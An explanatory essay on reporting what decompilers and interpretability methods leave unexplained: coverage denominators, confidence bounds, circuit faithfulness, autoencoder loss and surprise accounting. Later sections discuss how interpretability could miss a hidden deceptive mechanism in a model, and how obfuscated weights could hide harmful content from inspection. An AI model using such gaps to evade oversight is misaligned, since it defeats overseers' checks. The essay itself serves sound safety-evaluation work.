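Equivalence among all functions falls by 16.2 percentage points, but among functions that recompile it falls by less than four. If the rate in the last row had stayed at 74.1%, the overall rate at O3 would still have dropped to 38.0%, so functions that no longer recompile account for about 14 of the 16 points (14.3, or 13.6 if the calculation is done in the other order). Someone who wants to improve Hex-Rays on optimized code should probably start with the compilation errors.

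This doesn't prove that optimization hardly affects the behavior of decompiled code, because the functions that still compile at O3 may be the easier ones, and the others might have behaved wrongly even if they had compiled. Gao and colleagues' introduction describes a 36.11% drop in correctness at O3, but their table shows that 36.1% is the correctness rate at O3. The drop is 31% of the unoptimized rate.

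The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Averaged over all optimization levels, 34.6% of GPT-4o's functions were equivalent to the original, compared with 14.0% of angr's. Among functions that recompiled, angr was slightly ahead, at 63% to GPT-4o's 62%. An analyst who needs a replacement for one function should look at the overall rate, because a function that doesn't compile is no use. The rate among recompiled functions is better for someone who already has code that compiles and wants to know how far to trust it.

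The "all functions" denominator doesn't cover every function either. Gao and colleagues included only functions that ran when they gave the programs a set of saved inputs, so both denominators omit code that those inputs never reached, which may well include rarely used error handling.

To compare tools on equal terms, researchers often keep only the functions that every tool can process, as Basque and colleagues did for their 7,355 functions. The set then depends on which tools are compared. In one of their experiments on coreutils, comparing SAILR with Hex-Rays alone left 433 functions, and adding the other decompilers reduced this to 392. When a tool fails on a function, that function is dropped from every tool's score, so the failure isn't penalized. If the tools fail mostly on large functions, all of them will look better than on the full set. The comparison is still fair on the functions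 that remain, but researchers should also report how many functions each tool failed on.

Failures can be very unevenly distributed. Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, compared Ghidra with four language models on 318 programs from OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers. They compiled each program at four optimization settings and gave each language model four different prompts. That makes 318 × 4 × (4 × 4 + 1) = 21,624 decompilations, matching their reported total. They analyzed 19,223 of these, after dropping the attempts that produced no output and another 402 for which they couldn't compute all nine quality measures. They report 2,299 attempts without output, but their other totals imply 1,999.

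By the same arithmetic, Ghidra should have produced 1,272 outputs and each language model 5,088. The results table has only 213 for Ghidra and between 4,532 and 5,014 for each of the four models. Ghidra therefore accounts for 44% of the missing outputs, although it made only 6% of the attempts. This is easy to miss in the overall total of 19,223 out of 21,624. Yoda and colleagues give Ghidra an average quality score of 0.543, compared with about 0.64 for the three general-purpose models, and take this as support for using language models. But Ghidra's average covers only a sixth of its cases, and it could be too high or too low depending on which programs are missing.

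### Running a line doesn't show that it is right

Hu and colleagues measured the test coverage of the ten fixed tests that SymDec uses before its symbolic comparison.

| | Lines run | Branches taken |
|---|---|---|
| ExeBench functions | 93.1% | 87.3% |
| DecompileBench functions | 70.2% | 62.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 74.7% |

On the DecompileBench functions, the tests never took more than a third of the branches. SymDec still produced code that passed all ten tests in 98.8% of those tasks.

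These percentages leave out about 15% of the tasks, for which Hu and colleagues didn't have valid coverage results from every method they were comparing. If the tests ran none of the lines in the missing tasks, average coverage over all 960 tasks would be about 69%, and if they ran every line, it would be about 85%. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but a range like this is easy to calculate whenever a study reports how many cases it dropped.

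The figures also average each task's percentage, so a short function counts as much as a long one. Suppose the tests run all of a 10-line function and 38 lines of a 190-line function. The two percentages, 100% and 20%, average 60%, but the tests ran only 48 of the 200 lines, or 24%.

A test can't find a mistake in a line it never runs, but it can also run the line and miss the mistake. Suppose a decompiler loses the check on the height in `total_height`, so that its version adds up every point:

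```c
for (long i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total += pts[i].y;
```

A test in which all the points are above ground runs every line of the decompiled code and gives the right total. It also runs every line of the original. Only branch coverage on the original shows a gap, because the height check never comes out false. Counting branches therefore reveals more than counting lines. Researchers should measure coverage on the original program as well as on the decompiled code, because the decompiled code's denominator leaves out anything the decompiler dropped.

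Even full branch coverage of both programs can miss a difference between them. In the buffer check with the wrap-around error, with a capacity of 100, three tests take every branch of both versions: offsets of 84 and 85 with a length of 16, and any request longer than the buffer. The two versions agree on all three. The error appears only when the sum wraps around, which can happen on a branch of the faulty version that the tests already took.

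Hu and colleagues designed SymDec's search with this in mind. It alternates between looking for unvisited code and trying unusual routes through code it has already visited. On the ExeBench functions for which they measured coverage, inputs from symbolic execution ran 98.8% of the lines. But only 62.7% of all ExeBench tasks ended with code that passed the tests and a completed comparison that found no difference. Reaching nearly all the code was much easier than comparing what it does on all the modelled inputs.

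Test coverage in this sense is useless for most neural networks, because a single prompt runs practically the whole network. A prompt about Paris and a prompt about malware, for example, go through the same weight matrices. The exceptions are networks that send each token through only some of their parameters. Researchers can instead count how many features become active on at least one test prompt, but a feature that responds correctly on one prompt can still respond wrongly on another.

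### What an explanation of a network is a share of

The broadest denominator is the number of prompts that researchers tried to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. Their published case studies all come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

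This estimate from Lindsey and colleagues is unusually helpful, because readers of the case studies would otherwise not know how often the method fails. But the people who developed the method judged what counted as "satisfying", and the prompts they tried were not a random sample of what people ask Claude. The estimate is also for their 2025 method, so it may not apply to newer ones.

The failures matter most when someone uses the method to look for dangerous behavior. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that the method would reveal the problem a quarter of the time if it existed. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 7.7%:

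```
0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077
```

Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They write that if their methods found no problems, that would be only very modest evidence against a model being dangerous.

Within a prompt, coverage can be measured as a share of tokens. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, so an answer of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs, and researchers usually draw only a few. Which tokens are counted also affects how well the replacement model seems to work. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original's most likely token half of the time, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the confident predictions makes the test harder, since those are mostly easy tokens. Because wrong predictions are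 also excluded, the figure doesn't apply to the original model's mistakes, which are often what people most want to explain.

The replacement and completeness scores then weight each possible output by its probability. Suppose a model starts its answer with a refusal 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time. If features carry 90% of the influence on the refusal and none of the influence on "Sure", the weighted share is 0.97 × 0.9 ≈ 87%. That figure is reasonable for explaining why the model usually refuses, but the relevant share for explaining why it sometimes complies is zero.

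Some components don't appear in the denominator. Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, and this gap doesn't lower either score, as with the question about World War II. *Circuit Tracing* reports many prompts on which this gap made its graphs essentially useless.

Features are another possible denominator, and researchers can count them in several ways. If 100 features are active on a prompt and 60 have labels, the labeled features make up 60% of the active ones, but they could carry 90% of the influence on the output. The whole dictionary may contain millions of features, in which case both the active and the labeled features are a tiny fraction of it. The share of influence is usually the most relevant measure for explaining a single output, but all three assume that a label describes its feature properly.

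That assumption is often wrong. The *Circuit Tracing* researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Someone who labeled one of these features "say 'during'" would count it as explained, even though the label wrongly predicts that the feature will be active on the other prompts. A stricter count would credit a label only for new examples where it correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

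Finally, researchers can measure how well an explanation predicts the effects of changing something inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model, which reproduces the original's outputs exactly if nothing is changed. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. An explanation that accounts for all of a model's output on a prompt can therefore account for much less of its response to such changes.

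### How rare a failure random tests can rule out

Even when an explanation passes every test, it may still fail on inputs nobody tried. If the tests are a random sample, a short calculation shows how common such failures could be. Suppose the explanation fails on a share p of all inputs. Each random test then has a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

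```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

p ≈ 3/n          (since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small)
```

| Random tests, all passed | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

This is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, n tests would find at least one failure at least 95% of the time. One failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

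The bound is often less reassuring than the perfect score. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the explanation could still be wrong on three inputs in a thousand. If the model answers a million questions a day, the explanation could be wrong about 3,000 of those answers. For the values in the example, the wrap-around error affects about one offset in 270 million, so ruling out an error that rare would take about 800 million random tests.

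The tests also have to be new to whoever built the explanation. SymDec's ten tests don't support even the weak bound in the first row of the table, because they are fixed and the language model kept editing the code until it passed them. Similarly, prompts that a researcher used to find a circuit can't count as random tests of it.

Researchers can also easily overestimate how independent their tests are. Wang and colleagues built their prompts for the indirect-object circuit from 15 sentence templates. A researcher could generate 1,000 prompts from those templates, but if failures depend mainly on the template, the sample is closer to 15 independent tests than to 1,000. The bound would then be about 18% instead of 0.3%, and even this assumes the templates are a random sample of the sentences people write.

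The calculation also has to include tests that didn't run. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random prompts, 150 are too long for the hardware, and the explanation passes on the other 850. The bound of 3/850, or 0.35%, applies only to prompts short enough to run. The explanation might fail on every long prompt, so the researcher can't rule out a failure rate of 15% or slightly more across all prompts.

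More basically, the bound applies only to the mix of inputs the researcher sampled from. Suppose an explanation fails whenever the text is scrambled, like the malware request in *Circuit Tracing* whose scrambled words produced almost nothing but error nodes. If one prompt in 10,000 is scrambled, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will include none. Those tests would give a bound of 0.3%, which is correct for that mix because the true failure rate is 0.01%. But if people later scramble 5% of their prompts, the failure rate rises to 5%, almost 17 times the bound. If the original mix had contained no scrambled prompts, no number of tests from it would have revealed the problem.

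An adversary makes this much worse by choosing the inputs. Someone who knows about the wrap-around error can trigger it with every request, so the failure rate on random inputs hardly matters in that case. The researcher instead needs to know whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find. That requires searching for one, with a solver if the system is simple enough, or with people and programs that try to break the explanation.

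## Writing the statement of what is not explained

A circuit's score is hard to judge without knowing what the researcher compared the circuit with, which prompts they used and what they left out. Researchers can give this information in a short statement beside the score, using the nine-entry format below.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that an experiment could prove wrong |
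| Reference | What the researcher compared the explanation with, and how |
| Scope | The inputs and components that the claim covers |
| Marked remainder | What the method flags as unexplained, such as error nodes, and how large it is |
| Confirmed mismatches | Cases where the explanation and the system demonstrably differ |
| Unresolved cases | Tests that didn't finish or gave no clear verdict |
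| Untested inputs | Kinds of input that no test included |
| Exclusions | Cases and components that dropped out, with the reasons |
| Sensitivity | How far the numbers move with another ablation, metric or sample |

The statement has no entry for the hidden remainder, because a researcher who knew about an error would list it as a confirmed mismatch. Readers have to estimate the remainder from how hard the researcher looked for mismatches and how many turned up.

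When the entries are counts, the matches, mismatches, unresolved cases and excluded cases should add up to the number of cases the researcher started with. An entry without a figure should stay in the table, marked as blank. If the researcher deletes the row, readers may assume there was nothing to report, and entering a zero would imply that somebody had measured it.

### The indirect-object circuit, entry by entry

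Wang and colleagues described their circuit as 26 attention heads. Geng and colleagues ran a version of it with 963 connections on 100 held-out prompts. They ran each prompt three times, each time taking the signals for the excluded connections from a different donor prompt. The circuit chose the same name as the full model in 99.00% of these 300 runs and a different name in the other three.

| Entry | Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small |
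|---|---|
| Claim | These 963 connections are enough to choose the name that the full model chooses |
| Reference | The full model's answer, right or wrong, with resampling on all other connections |
| Scope | 963 connections; 100 held-out prompts from one template, with the repeated name second |
| Marked remainder | Wang and colleagues don't understand the attention patterns of the heads that steer away from the repeated name, or the effects of the perceptrons and layer normalization. Size: blank |
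| Confirmed mismatches | 3 of 300 runs, on one to three prompts. In the 26-head version, removing selected heads makes circuit and model differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference |
| Unresolved cases | Unfinished runs: none. Why removing those heads has such a large effect: unknown. Prompts on which the model nearly ties: blank |
| Untested inputs | The opposite name order, other templates, and all other text |
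| Exclusions | The search for the circuit covered only attention heads. Prompts dropped: blank |
| Sensitivity | Agreement under mean or zero ablation: blank. Faithfulness ranked a worse circuit above this one in 8 of 180 comparisons under resampling, 61 under mean ablation and 7 under zero ablation |

The 99% needs a baseline, which Geng and colleagues' edited circuits provide. Each row after the first is an average over 30 of them.

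| Connections replaced | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 48 | 94.7% |
| 96 | 87.0% |
| 193 | 66.2% |
| 482 | 53.0% |
| 722 | 47.7% |

A circuit with three-quarters of its connections replaced still agrees with the model about half the time, the same as guessing between the two names. The useful range of scores is therefore about 50% to 100%. At the top of the table, replacing one connection made almost no difference, so a score of 99% can't confirm that any particular connection belongs in the circuit. The discovery method EAP-IG also found 30 different circuits of the same size, which agreed with the model 98.1% of the time on average. Many sets of 963 connections can apparently reproduce these answers, and the agreement score doesn't show which of them the model uses.

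The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is consistent with the 99%. The 87% is a share of the model's logit difference, and a circuit whose logit difference is an eighth smaller than the model's can still give "Mary" the higher logit.

One to three mismatches in 100 prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as roughly 5% to 8% on this template, assuming the prompts are a random sample from it. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for the opposite name order, but they used mean ablation and a different measure, so the entry for that order stays under untested inputs.

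Two of the blanks matter more than the others. Geng and colleagues measured agreement only under resampling, so a reader can't tell from their results whether the 99% would hold under a different ablation. Miller and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might change. Their score for the circuit was systematically lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and under mean ablation it rose with the number of prompts they averaged over. The other blank is the size of what Wang and colleagues say they don't understand, which could be a detail or half of the mechanism.

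A two-sentence version for an abstract might be: "On 100 prompts from one template, these 963 connections chose the same name as GPT-2 small in 99% of runs. We have not tested them on any other text."

### What a single number leaves out

Researchers often want one number for how much an explanation covers, partly because it makes methods easy to compare. A common choice is the share of loss recovered, which can be high even when an autoencoder has badly damaged the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which has 16 million features and recovers 98.2% of the loss. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

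Both figures describe the same reconstructions. The first is high because of its baseline, which replaces the activations with zeros. The autoencoder works on the residual stream, the running total that carries information from each layer to the next, and setting it to zero ruins the model. With invented numbers, suppose the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 with zeros. An autoencoder that raises it to 2.18 has then recovered 98.2%:

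```
1 − (2.18 − 2.0) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 0.982
```

An increase of 0.18 in loss is substantial for a language model, because it means the model gives the right token about 16% less probability on average (a geometric mean). Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute for this reason. They need the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute to find how much compute would produce the damaged model's loss.

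The compute figure gives a better sense of the damage, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the autoencoder explains 10% of GPT-4 and leaves 90% unexplained. It also doesn't show whether the model became slightly worse at everything or lost a few abilities completely, which matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare dangerous ability. It covers only one point in the network, five-sixths of the way through, on passages of 64 tokens.

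The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, takes a different approach in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. *Surprise accounting* measures an explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. The total has two parts:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise that remains, given the explanation
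```

The first part counts the things in the explanation that just happened to be so. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who knows the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with some NOT gates on their inputs. It takes eight true-or-false inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads.

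An observer might first notice that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. A pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits to specify and reduces the surprise a little further. Every AND in the top half of the circuit also corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and every OR to an AND. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

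| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A shorter or more complete explanation gets a better total, so a lookup table scores well only if there is no simpler pattern to find. But the two middle rows have nearly the same total even though one leaves 15 bits more unexplained, so a report should give both the length of the explanation and the number of bits it leaves unexplained.

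The first part is also hard to measure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers using the explanation's length but rejects it as too crude because some steps are more surprising than others. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of ARC's post, a researcher working on such explanations concedes that the accounting often remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal". Two careful people could probably get different totals for the same explanation of a real network.

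A proof can give a number that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Their proofs use an interpretation of the model to avoid checking every input. The proofs assume the worst case for whatever the interpretation doesn't explain, which Gross and colleagues describe as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values possible.

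| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model as three separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the interpretation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one technique ("mean+diff") | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the separate quantities that a proof still treats as unknown. For the first proof, 2³⁰ matches one quantity for each of the model's 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million possible inputs. That proof gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model. The second proof is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower, which is good evidence that the interpretation is mostly right.

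The models were right 99.92% of the time, so the gap between that and 70.2% comes from the worst-case assumptions. A reader who saw only the 70.2% could easily take it as a sign of a poor model or a poor interpretation. The last two rows have the same rounded length and the same number of unexplained dimensions, but one bound is twice the other. So the bound depends on the mathematician's technique as well as on how much of the model anyone understands.

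*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. The evidence in Gross and colleagues' paper comes only from networks with one layer, one attention head and no perceptrons. They warn that small unexplained errors can add up across components until the bound is useless. ARC thinks this rules out proofs for large networks. In explaining the same small model, ARC estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. The resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but they come with no guarantee.

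| Number | What to report beside it |
|---|---|
| Share of loss recovered | The rise in loss, and the baseline |
| Equivalent training compute | The abilities that suffered most, and the layer |
| Total surprise | Its two parts, and how the researcher counted the first |
| Proven accuracy | The measured accuracy, and the length of the proof |

### Showing that something exists and showing that nothing does

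The claim determines how much of a network an explanation has to cover. To show that GPT-2 small contains heads that copy names, Wang and colleagues needed only to find some. They took the model's early representation of each name, passed it through a head's weights, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for all three main name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result would hold even if they had overlooked something elsewhere in the model.

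Claiming that no other heads could copy the name would have been much riskier. Wang and colleagues noticed the backup name movers only after removing the main ones, and just four of the eight backups they identified closely resembled the originals. A researcher who had studied every head in ordinary runs could still have wrongly concluded that there were no backups.

A reverse engineer can demonstrate a vulnerability after reading one function and ignoring most of the program. But to show that a program has no vulnerabilities of some kind, they have to consider all the code that could contain one, including functions that the decompiler failed on.

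Claims about AI safety are often of the second type, such as the claim that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users. If a researcher again starts with a 10% suspicion that there is one and finds nothing, the remaining probability depends on how reliably the method would have found a real one.

| Share of real problems the method finds | Probability left after finding nothing |
|---|---|
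| 25% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lowering the figure from 7.7% to 1.1% requires a method that finds nine in ten problems. The researcher also has to measure this detection rate by testing the method on networks with such problems planted in them. The rate may be lower for problems that nobody thought to plant.

ARC argues that the absence of structure is hard to prove in general. Mathematicians haven't even proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, although almost everyone expects it. In an image network, one curve-detecting neuron may feed another. To guarantee how the second will respond, a researcher would have to rule out every other neuron that might cancel the first one's signal. ARC instead proposes assuming that no such neuron exists until someone points one out. This is a sensible way to estimate the response, but a claim of absence then depends entirely on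 how thoroughly people searched.

Rare behavior is particularly difficult to measure because random tests seldom reach it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the probability of rare outputs from the weights. Using about as much compute as sampling, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for outputs 100 times rarer than sampling could detect. This is promising, but the networks had random weights, whereas trained networks contain learned structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the group's researchers acknowledges that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure.

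The same post raises a more basic problem. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would never be enough to show that it contains nothing harmful. ARC therefore plans to monitor networks during training, while their structure is forming.

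### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers would say that measuring what is left unexplained misses the point of interpretability. In the joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues compare the field to biology, which has never needed a complete account of an organism. Darwin's theory drew on careful observations such as the variation in finches' beaks, and geneticists worked out the rules of inheritance long before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Doctors use medicines that work even when nobody fully understands why. On this view, researchers should use whatever combination of tools helps them predict and fix a model's behavior, and the percentage of a model that has been explained is of little use, as it would be for a cell.

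This is a strong argument against making complete explanation the goal. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. Aiming for complete explanation can even produce explanations that are no use to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims for an algorithm to understand the network fully, using explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

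Someone who uses a partial explanation needs to know what it doesn't cover. A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, but needs to know the dose, which patients took part in the trials, and what the side effects were. Suppose a developer finds a feature that detects requests for malware and builds a filter on it. The filter may be very useful even if the rest of the network is unexplained, but the developer's colleagues need to know whether anyone tested it on scrambled text or on languages other than English.

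Pragmatic researchers often provide this kind of information already. The joint review compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program, because the graph shows how the model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The review also reports that the graphs seem to miss a known structure. Other research suggests language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs show features that look like lookup table entries. A reader of either warning knows not to treat one graph as the model's method for addition.

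OpenAI included a similar warning when it announced its GPT-4 autoencoder in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*. The post gives the loss in equivalent compute and says many features are hard to interpret and the researchers have no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. Lower reconstruction error would not fix that last problem, so the warning about it should appear beside any claim that relies on the features' labels.

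The pragmatic view justifies a shorter statement. A researcher who claims only that a filter catches malware requests can list most of the network under exclusions in a single line and concentrate on mismatches and untested inputs. The natural reference for comparison is then the best filter that doesn't use interpretability.

### When the remainder becomes a score

When researchers compete to leave the least unexplained, their methods can improve the score by moving what is unexplained to where the score doesn't count it. The DREAM decompiler did this when it replaced gotos with conditions that were harder to read. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an automatic search will find whatever raises the score.

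Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited features and assigns one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, which is the best possible result on both error and sparsity. But it would explain nothing, because each feature would describe only one activation.

Scores for labels can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's paper mentions a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all these examples and got a high score from an earlier automatic method, although the feature is inactive for most uses of the word. That method gave too much weight to whether the label covers the feature's active examples and too little to whether the feature is active wherever the label applies. A researcher who kept the highest-scoring labels would end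 up with labels that are too broad. The count of dead features, which never become active, can also mislead, because the joint review warns that one remedy can keep features active without their contributing anything meaningful.

For circuits, the clearest evidence comes from a network whose mechanism Geng and colleagues knew. On one InterpBench task, they compared the correct circuit with edited versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, the edited circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 72% of these comparisons, even though it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the correct one. An automatic search that maximized this score could therefore have rejected the correct circuit.

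A researcher can also make the statement look better without learning anything, for instance by moving difficult prompts from the mismatches to the exclusions, or by narrowing the claim after seeing the results. Writing down the claim, the prompts and the tolerance before running the tests prevents most of this. If the claim changes later, the statement should include the original claim and its result.

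It also helps to keep the measure that guides the search separate from the reported measure. If a tool selects its circuit for faithfulness under resampling, a high score on that measure is weak evidence, and someone other than the tool's developer should choose the inputs and ablations for the final test. When developers report a smaller remainder for a new version of a method, reviewers can compare the old and new statements to see whether another entry grew. A drop in error nodes from 40% to 25%, for example, would be much less impressive if the number of active features had tripled or the number of excluded prompts had doubled.
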